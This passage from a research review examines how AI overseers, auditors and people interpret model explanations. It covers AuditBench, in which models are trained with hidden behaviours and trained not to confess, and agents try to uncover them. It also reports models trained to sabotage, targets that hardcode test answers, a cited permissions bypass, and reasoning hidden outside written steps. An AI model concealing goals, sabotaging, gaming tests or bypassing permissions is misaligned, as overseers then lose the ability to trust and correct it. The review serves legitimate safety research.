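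Forty-eight people rated six explanations, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.69. All six explained predictions by XGBoost or the neural network, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would also put logistic regression first. The correlation covers only 32 pairs of averages, for four text explanations on eight criteria, and could largely reflect agreement that the explanations were clearer than they were useful for making decisions.

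The faithfulness ratings also had little to do with one direct test of faithfulness, in which the researchers removed the inputs that an explanation ranked as most important and measured how much the model's output changed. If the explanation is right, the change should be large. The correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and the size of the change was −0.13. The ratings correlated strongly with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, although Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP generally scored higher than LIME on both faithfulness and stability.

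### Written and unwritten reasoning

The format of a model's reasoning also affects how legible it is. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, usually in ordinary language that is very easy to read, and a second model can monitor these steps for problems. Computation inside the network leaves no text, so a monitor needs tools such as SAEs or NLAs to learn anything about it.

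Written steps are not the whole mechanism, however. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408" after working out the answer some other way. A reader could confirm that every step is correct without learning how the model reached its answer. In the earlier case of the faulty calculation tool, Claude's answer left out the conflict, which an overseer would want to know about.

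Overseers may be right to prefer models that write out their reasoning, because the text gives them evidence they would otherwise lack. But they could also give too much credit to a model that writes plausible steps while doing the important reasoning outside the text. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train a model to hide a known part of its reasoning and test whether overseers still rate it as easier to monitor than a model that writes nothing.

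### Records of checking and the threshold for approval

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how a written record of how someone supposedly checked the work affects an overseer's decisions. Five language models acted as overseers in 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or violated exactly one. The overseer saw a set of customer reviews along with the recommendation, which it had to accept or reject.

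The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the record. There was no record, a four-step summary, a detailed check of each requirement, or a detailed check plus a claim to have verified one particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was about the requirement the recommendation violated, so the claim was false. The researchers wrote the records from templates, so the records were not a model's real reasoning.

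Overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with every type of record, so confident records did not make them too trusting. However, the records led them to reject more of the correct recommendations. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no record to 60% with the two most detailed ones. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates two possible reasons for such a change:

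d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of flawed work that an overseer rejects, F is the share of correct work it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. d′ measures how well the overseer can tell flawed work from correct work, and c measures its threshold for rejecting work, with a lower value meaning that it rejects more readily. Between no record and the fullest one, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose only from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which on its own could look like a loss of ability.

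Part of the problem was that the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. About 60% of the wrongful rejections in this condition cited the difficulty of matching reviews to restaurants. In a second condition, the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, and this reason disappeared completely. Wrongful rejections became less common, but for three models they still rose with the record:

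| Overseer | Names missing, no record (%) | Names missing, fullest record (%) | Names added, no record (%) | Names added, fullest record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58 | 96 | 25 | 65 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53 | 75 | 26 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 58 | 5 | 30 |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without the restaurant names, wrongful rejections rose from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, but neither trend was statistically significant. With the names, their rates stayed roughly flat. The effect therefore depends on the overseer, and five models are too few to show why.

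Length may explain some of the increase, because more detailed records were also longer. But the longest record, with the extra claim, led to no more wrongful rejections than the detailed check without it. A stricter control would add the same amount of irrelevant text. When the reviews had names, many overseers gave a different reason, which was that no review confirmed that the restaurant met one of the requirements. A record that lists each requirement may prompt an overseer to look for proof of each one.

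For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed record without restaurant names prevented about 7 missed errors but led to about 105 more wrongful rejections. That would be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about fifteen times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, which is plausible in some safety work. The study can't show how records affect the detection of hidden errors, because a review revealing the error was always visible.

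Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence that the form of a record can change whether overseers approve the same work. However, the overseers were approving a restaurant recommendation, not deciding which AI system to trust. The result also goes against the simplest version of the worry about familiar vocabulary, since the familiar language of careful checking made overseers less willing to approve.

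### From scores to the choice of a design

None of these studies describes a laboratory, regulator or buyer choosing a design because a language model found it interpretable. They also don't document whether designs that score as interpretable are then judged safe.

Cost and performance offer a simpler explanation for some existing choices. As Herbst and colleagues point out, developers mainly adopt MoE models because they need less computation, and any gain in interpretability is a side effect. Sparse transformers are easier to interpret, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that they are extremely expensive to train and run, and that developers will probably never use the method to train the most capable models directly. Making the weights sparser also reduces a model's abilities, and the OpenAI team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens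 of millions of nonzero weights.

Scores could still influence designs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could use the share of interpretable weights to compare architectures, decide which weights to remove, or even train a model to have more of them. Training for the score would create an incentive like the one in Agentic-imodels, where the search improved printed descriptions separately from the models' predictions. A network might learn to do the work that can be described with a few weights and spread the rest over many weights whose individual effects are too small to measure. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels for experts as tentative and testing them by intervening in the network, and advise against relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

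## How explanations affect the decisions of auditors and people

An explanation can only make an AI system safer if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers study this step by planting a known problem in a model to see whether an auditor finds it, or by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong to see when they accept it. The experiments below show how often good evidence leads to a correct conclusion, and what prevents it from doing so. None of them describes one mechanism in both familiar and unfamiliar words and compares the decisions that follow.

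### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some grow much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

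The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in all but one of the 13 configurations it also has an extra tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | What the agent receives | Success (%) |
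|---|---|---|
| Automated text completion | The target's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0 |
| Automated user sampling | Messages the target writes in the user's place | 53.2 |
| Automated prefilling | Replies that begin with words chosen by the tool | 51.6 |
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques without automation | The same kinds of text, from the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
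| Petri | Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Replies given while the tool pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

In the automated versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the tool runs them all and returns the results.

Tools that read or change activations had mixed effects. The tools included SAEs and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations). They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on targets with the stronger training.

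AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every target has a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised. Success on it therefore doesn't show that an auditor can correctly judge whether a model is safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, and five models are a small sample.

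### From evidence to a correct guess

Tools that surface accurate evidence often fail to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". To assess the evidence separately, they ran each tool on fixed prompts and had a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judge whether each output pointed to it. The judge's task is easier than the agent's, because a clue is more obvious to a reader who knows the answer, so we should expect some gap with any auditor.

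Part of the problem is that agents don't make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have used anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up on ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made targets claim faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

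The agents could fail to form the right hypothesis even with a relevant clue. Some target models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE labels for these models mentioned input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

The amount and variety of evidence probably affected the agent's success more than whether the evidence was in a familiar form. The three best tools all return ordinary text, but the same techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts. Automation raised success by about 17 to 23 points without changing the kind of text the agent read. Petri's summaries are plain prose and SAE labels are short English phrases, yet Petri lowered the overall success rate and SAEs provided little benefit.

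One failure does look like a preference for a familiar category. Petri's summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm of some targets, but agents misread it as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Sycophancy is among the best-known faults of language models, so the agents may have given an odd behaviour the nearest standard name. Researchers could test whether vocabulary has this effect more generally by giving agents the same SAE features with standard labels, with unusual but accurate labels, and with only the texts that activate them, then comparing the agents' guesses.

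### When interpretability tools helped

In 2025, Anthropic tested an earlier investigator agent on a model with a hidden goal. In that case, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to success. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

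The two results are compatible. The 2025 agent faced one target, while AuditBench averages results across 56. The target in the 2025 game had learned about the flaws it exploited partly from documents, and AuditBench's activation tools also helped most with models trained on documents. Natural language autoencoders later showed the same pattern in a similar game. Anthropic developed and tested the 2025 agent on the same game, so its result may not carry over to other models.

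In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help an agent understand the cause of a behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviours, edits the prompt and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the effect of each edit. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier audits, but none improved the predictions.

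The tools helped in some cases. For example, the NLA's output helped Claude predict a coding error that the model Gemma made because of misleading parameter names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were usually already visible in the transcript. The outputs almost never stated that one caused the other. The NLA's familiar wording was therefore not enough to make its evidence useful.

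This affects real safety assessments, because Anthropic uses such tools in the system cards it publishes about its models. Karvonen and colleagues cite the claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", which is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not seen this as legitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive, and separating what the tools revealed from what the transcript already showed. Most behaviours in their test were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may work better on the more sophisticated behaviours that system cards discuss.

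### Explanations for an energy-grid agent

Even a correct account of a transparent mechanism can mislead the person who relies on it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies an agent that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. The agent represents its belief about demand as an explicit probability distribution, with a best estimate of the level, trend and volatility and a measure of uncertainty. It moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini then explains the agent's action in one sentence.

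The researchers raised every demand reading by 600 megawatts (MW) for ten hourly steps. The agent's belief drifted by up to 490 MW, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations pointed out a mismatch with earlier demand, called the reading suspicious or recommended a check. At the last step, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as routine.

The explanations were faithful to the agent, which believed that demand was higher and acted on that belief. The error was in the data, so an operator needed an intermediary that would check the agent's input as well as describe its reasoning.

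It is unclear whether a careful reader could have spotted the error. At the last step, the false reading was 52,780 MW, 480 MW above the forecast of 52,300 MW. The agent's average error without tampering was 403 MW, so this difference was not unusual. The explainers saw only the current step and the previous belief, so they could not compare readings over several hours. They were also prompted to focus on practical implications, "not the math".

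Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error and did not run a simple statistical detector on the same readings. Their result would be good evidence that the explainers were at fault if such a detector easily caught the error, but would mainly show that the error was small if the detector missed it too. They also used a strict definition of a flag and have not yet counted milder expressions of doubt.

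In a separate test, the language models explained cases where the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction. They justified the action in 80 to 95% of cases, with 20 cases per model. They usually cited the right numbers but described the action as cautious, as smoothing out demand or as following the forecast. The researchers asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies a good reason, and did not try a neutral question. They also had no record of how they selected the cases. No operators took part in either test, so the study measures the explanations, not the decisions people would make with them.

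### Loan decisions with a GPT-4 assistant

Language models can also put the output of technical explanation methods into plain words for the people who use a system. In the position paper *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (April 2025), Suh, Alperin and colleagues warn that such translations can make people rely too much on a system without helping them understand it. Their evidence includes a large experiment on loans and a small one on how people react to summaries.

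In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The other groups could also use five standard explanation methods, including SHAP, through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats or a GPT-4 assistant. The second scripted chat steered people towards the factors they had used when deciding alone.

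The averages below include how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to correct advice:

| Explanations | Final accuracy (%) | Kept a correct answer (%) | Switched to correct advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 57 | 35 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 29 | 50 |
| Scripted chat | 67 | 23 | 60 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own factors | 64 | 26 | 52 |
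| GPT-4 assistant | 63 | 11 | 48 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People gave up correct answers more often with each kind of explanation than with none. Those using the GPT-4 assistant did this significantly more often than those using the dashboard. They were also worse at identifying which inputs mattered most to the loan model, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

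In the original results, perceived trust in the system was not significantly higher with the assistant than with the dashboard, and it tended to be slightly lower. This does not support Suh and colleagues' statement that the assistant also increased trust. People followed more wrong advice without reporting more trust, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

The dashboard and the assistant drew on the same five explanation methods, so this experiment comes fairly close to testing how wording affects human decisions. But the assistant answered free-form questions, and its answers could differ from the dashboard in content as well as wording. The participants also judged loan applicants, not whether the loan model was safe to use.

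In the smaller study, Crisan and colleagues gave ten people language-model summaries of LIME explanations. According to Suh and colleagues, the summaries made the explanations sound more plausible rather than more transparent. Some participants accepted them at face value, while others rejected them when they conflicted with their own view of the data. Ten people are too few to show how common either reaction is. In another small study that Suh and colleagues cite, 20 people generally preferred such narratives to plots of SHAP values, but preferring an explanation is weak evidence of understanding it.

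### Checking a model that is usually right

People who know that a model is usually right may struggle to notice when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, using difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was correct 75% of the time.

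In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Overall, accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. It did make people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison. However, people's stated probabilities were less accurate with the arguments. The Brier score, which measures error in such probabilities, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without.

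In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or did both. This strategy might not work on a model that gives consistent but wrong answers.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation of "cry", for example, one point on the list was to look up the exact meaning of the verb in each option.

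The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Yet experts had judged that, for each question GPT-4 got wrong, the list included at least one suggestion likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. As with AuditBench's agent, useful leads did not reliably produce a correct conclusion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, but a stronger one could be harder to check because its mistakes would be rarer and its arguments probably more convincing.

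### Explanations that improved decisions

Showing people less can work better than showing them everything. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people predicted someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from a model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might support the advice. People's accuracy did not improve significantly, whether they saw these analyses all at once or one by one.

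Li and colleagues then built an algorithm that chose which analyses to show, using data on how people had responded to them. With this selection, people made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than when the researchers presented the analyses in other ways. The algorithm typically showed fewer but more informative analyses.

GPT-4 had no access to the inner workings of the model giving the advice. The researchers asked GPT-4 to justify the advice and told it that the study aimed to increase trust in AI. Its analyses could therefore be plausible without containing anything true about how the model worked. Decisions improved through predicting how people would react to the analyses, so the experiment shows that explanations can lead to better decisions even if nobody understands the system any better.

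Explanations and conversations may also help more when people have knowledge the model lacks. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people did well partly by answering what they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This advantage will shrink as models gain knowledge. A review of 106 experiments, which they cite, similarly found that people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

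Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interventions helped people make more correct decisions when the AI was wrong. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might reject the one that best helped people catch errors.

### An assistant that argues against the system

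Suh and colleagues propose that language models act as devil's advocates, challenging a system's output and the explanations for it. They list prompts that tell the model to point out uncertainty, offer competing explanations, look for bias or show how a small change in the input would change the decision. They have not tested these prompts. Their closest evidence is an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which groups deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendations found a devil's advocate useful.

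The experiments on people give the idea some support. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In the loan experiment, comparing people's own factors with the model's did not significantly help either.

An assistant that always objects may also lead people to reject more good advice, as detailed records of checking led some AI overseers to do. Suppose it leads people to reject an extra 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations and an extra 10 of every 100 correct ones. If a system is right 70% of the time, then for every 1,000 recommendations, people would reject an extra 120 wrong ones and an extra 70 correct ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they would reject only an extra 20 wrong ones but an extra 95 correct ones. So as the system gets more accurate,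 a missed error has to do more harm for the objections to be worthwhile.

Like any other intermediary, a devil's advocate may misread an unfamiliar mechanism. A fluent but unfounded objection could then waste a person's time, much as false confessions wasted the time of AuditBench's agent.

Some of the proposed objections are easier to check than others. A loan officer can't test "There could be factors that aren't obvious." But "The decision would change if the applicant earned 10% less" is a claim about the mechanism, and the assistant can check it by rerunning the loan model before raising the objection.

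## Whether language models can learn unfamiliar representations

A language model that has never seen a notation can sometimes learn it by reading the documentation, trying examples and checking the results. Newer models tend to be better at this, so a bias towards familiar vocabulary might fade without anyone changing the systems under review. Many of the experiments in earlier sections could not have shown this kind of learning, because they gave the model one attempt and no way to test its answer.

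The Face/Off study showed that warning a model about the problem isn't enough. Researchers have had more success letting models experiment.

### Refining labels by experiment

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) proposes that some features seem unexplainable only because the usual labelling method gives the language model a single attempt. Its agents guess what a feature responds to, write new texts to test the guess, see where the feature fires and revise the label.

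In the earlier example, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An agent that first labeled it "the word 'stop'" could test the sentence "The bus stop closed", find that the feature doesn't fire, and narrow the label.

On features that are hard to interpret, the agents' labels had 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than labels from existing methods. Some features that had looked opaque to the researchers also turned out to be explainable, including one that fires on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. But we can't tell from this average gain how many of the hard features became explainable.

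*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also found that refined labels were usually better than the first ones. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, which suggests that refinement mainly fixes labels that are too broad or leave out a condition. For one feature, the missing condition was that the text had to be colloquial French. When the first label remained the best, the feature was usually poorly defined or responded to several unrelated things. For one feature, refinement never settled on a single explanation.

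In a third study, the LessWrong forum post *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model only matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software. Human experts using the tools on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, scored lower than both. The agent's labels could still be better in ways the scores don't measure, since even the incomplete label "stop" can get a perfect fuzzing score.

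These studies compare labelling methods but don't compare familiar patterns with unfamiliar ones. To find out whether experiments reduce a bias toward familiar patterns, researchers would have to check whether refinement helps more with patterns that have no common name.

### A small language for describing features

Another approach is to give the labelling model a more precise notation than English. Boggust, Ren and colleagues designed a small structured language in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) after looking through thousands of features by hand. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. A pattern can combine these in sequence, include alternatives or optional parts, or apply only in a context such as politics.

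For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", the description is

`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

The "stop" feature would be

`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features per layer from three SAEs, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B. The prompt gave it only a short definition of the new language and a few examples, but its structured descriptions were about as accurate as its prose. A formal test showed that they were no more than 5% worse than prose on one measure for all three SAEs, and on each of two other measures for one SAE. A model can therefore learn an invented notation quickly, at least when the notation resembles a familiar one and uses ordinary English words.

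The structured descriptions were also more consistent. When the researchers described the same feature several times from different samples of text, the structured descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two prose methods. This comparison somewhat favours the structured language, because two prose labels can differ in wording but mean the same thing.

If a feature responds to many unrelated things, its description in the language becomes an incoherent list. `[:field musician:]` is too loose for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, because it also seems to cover the word "guitarist". The language also describes only the text that activates a feature, so it can't directly express an effect such as promoting gendered pronouns.

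GPT-4o-mini sometimes made grammatical errors with the structured language, such as misreading one of its components. With prose descriptions, its mistakes were usually about the feature, not the language. Boggust and colleagues warn that if models are biased towards natural language, structured languages will be harder to adopt in automated interpretability. An evaluator that misreads a correct description will mark it down, so the better notation would get a lower score.

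### New words for machine concepts

Semantic regexes still use existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models need new ones. Their premise is that machines divide up the world differently from people, and they expect some mismatch even where the concepts seem the same, as with "sentiment". A new word reminds researchers that they have yet to work out what the concept is, where a familiar label would hide the difference. People can also combine a new word with others in a sentence, which they can't do with a page of explanation.

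Their best example comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The players were able to learn the concepts, which were new to them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts, because such systems will do things people don't yet know how to do. This is their reply to the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They concede that existing words may be enough if the description is long enough, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses without the word "house".

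The second objection seems stronger for oversight than Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim allow. A reviewer who needs to understand one unusual mechanism may prefer a long description in plain English to a short word that nobody can define yet. As the three researchers themselves say, being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

### Experiments with new words

Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). They added one embedding for each word and trained only that embedding. The training examples paired requests for "a [new word] answer" with answers that had the intended property, such as being a single sentence.

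They then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma listed synonyms and answered a questionnaire, which a Gemini model summarised into a longer description. To check these, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the word. They measured the share of the gap closed:

share = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of that gap, which works out at about 2 sentences per answer. The results for all seven concepts were:

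| Concept | New word (%) | Long description (%) | First synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

Gemma could often describe a word well enough to reproduce its effect, but a description that works on a model may still mislead a person. Its description of the word for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. This description made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples, but a person who read it would expect gibberish rather than incorrect answers.

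The clearest case is "lack", which Gemma gave as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". If one model used "lack" in this sense in a report and another model checked it, both could interpret the word in a way that no human reader would guess.

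All seven concepts already have ordinary English descriptions. A separate experiment included one that is harder to put into words: answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a trained word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better than the word (92% compared with 74%). New words may therefore be most useful for concepts that are hard to convey in other ways, although this is only one such concept.

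*Concept Tokens* (2026) found a limit to the method. A trained word for the Eiffel Tower activated what the model already knew about it. A word for a fictional tower in Montevideo conveyed the general idea of a landmark there, but the model tended to make up the details. An intermediary that learned a new word for an unfamiliar mechanism might similarly understand the general idea but get the details wrong.

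### Learning a new programming language

Programming languages give a better measure of how much tools help, because researchers can run the code that models write. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei first released in June 2024. Unlike Brainfuck, Cangjie wasn't designed to be difficult, so low scores are more likely to reflect unfamiliarity.

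The researchers translated 155 standard Python problems into Cangjie. In one condition, the model could search the documentation several times before answering. In another, it was an agent that could browse the documentation, run code and try its solution on public tests. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Model | No help | Documentation | Documentation and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
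| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 47 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 53 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 66 | 82 |

When Shen, Cheng and colleagues stopped the Qwen agent from running and testing code, its score fell from 74% to 54%, about what it had scored with documentation search alone.

They did not report Python scores for the same models. Sharma and Chopra cite scores of up to 95% for the best systems on such problems in mainstream languages. If we assume these models would also score 95% in Python, documentation closed 41 to 52% of the gap between their scores without help and their Python scores, and the full set of tools closed 65 to 75%. These are rough estimates for models from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

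The results for the odd languages in Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench are more extreme. Documentation alone did very little, and three worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the percentages solved were:

| Language | Documentation | Up to five rounds of feedback | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
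| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The last column comes from the later study by Sharma and colleagues, in which agents kept their files between problems, could run code without limit and had three chances to submit. Tools closed almost the whole gap for GPT-5.4 but only about a tenth of it for Kimi K2.5, which averaged 11.3% as an agent.

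Progress has also been fast. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench project page listed a best agent result of 13.8% on Brainfuck. By June, GPT-5.4 had solved nearly every problem, though the more generous set-up may explain part of the difference.

Much of this success came from writing programs in a familiar language to generate the unfamiliar code. Several languages worked for this. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, but only 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

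### From writing to reading

An intermediary mostly reads existing systems, whereas these tests mainly involve writing code. The closest task in the Cangjie study is repair, in which the model receives a complete program with one bug. Without help, the three models fixed 56 to 66% of 32 programs, far more than they could write from scratch. Having valid code to read evidently helped. With documentation and tools, they fixed 72 to 91%.

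Models did worse when they had the rules of a language but couldn't run any code. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked 11 models to write out every step of a program's execution under the supplied rules. Most got none of the programs right, and the best got only 35% right. Marinov and colleagues asked only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke, but accuracy still fell as programs became longer and more complex.

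A current agent might avoid these errors by turning the supplied rules into an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and using it to run the code. Neither study tried this. It would be a good test of the objection, because the agent would have to learn the notation to read a mechanism and not just to produce working code. But an intermediary that runs a system learns only how the system behaves on the inputs tried, as with FunSearch's program c14.

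### The cost of learning

Even if an agent can learn an unfamiliar notation, doing so takes time and computation. If learning it uses a third of a fixed audit budget, the unfamiliar system gets a third less checking than a familiar one. A reviewer could reasonably approve the familiar system first because there is more evidence about it, but the missing evidence is not a sign that the unfamiliar mechanism is less safe.

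When Sharma and colleagues let agents run code more often, Claude Opus 4.6 improved, but the weaker Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero on Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Opus also solved more of the first 20 Brainfuck problems than Sonnet 4.6 while writing fewer tokens, because it found a reusable strategy earlier.

Others can reuse what one agent has learned, if it comes as working code. The researchers gave weaker agents either written advice based on the strongest agents' methods or a small library of helper code, without any solved problems. The numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, were:

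| Agent | No help | Written advice | Helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The developer of an unfamiliar design could do something similar by publishing an interpreter, tests and conversion tools with it. This would move much of the work from reviewers to the developer, who already knows the notation. Reviewers would still have to check that the tools represent the system correctly.

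### What a person can understand

A person also has to understand the result. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Few people could read the Brainfuck, but a programmer could read the Python and run it to confirm that it produces the same code, which makes the Python a reliable guide to the Brainfuck.

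Labels and new words can't be checked that exactly. A description can be tested by putting it back into a prompt and seeing whether it has the right effect on a model, and "lack" partly passes that test. RECAP's training helps only with content chosen in advance.

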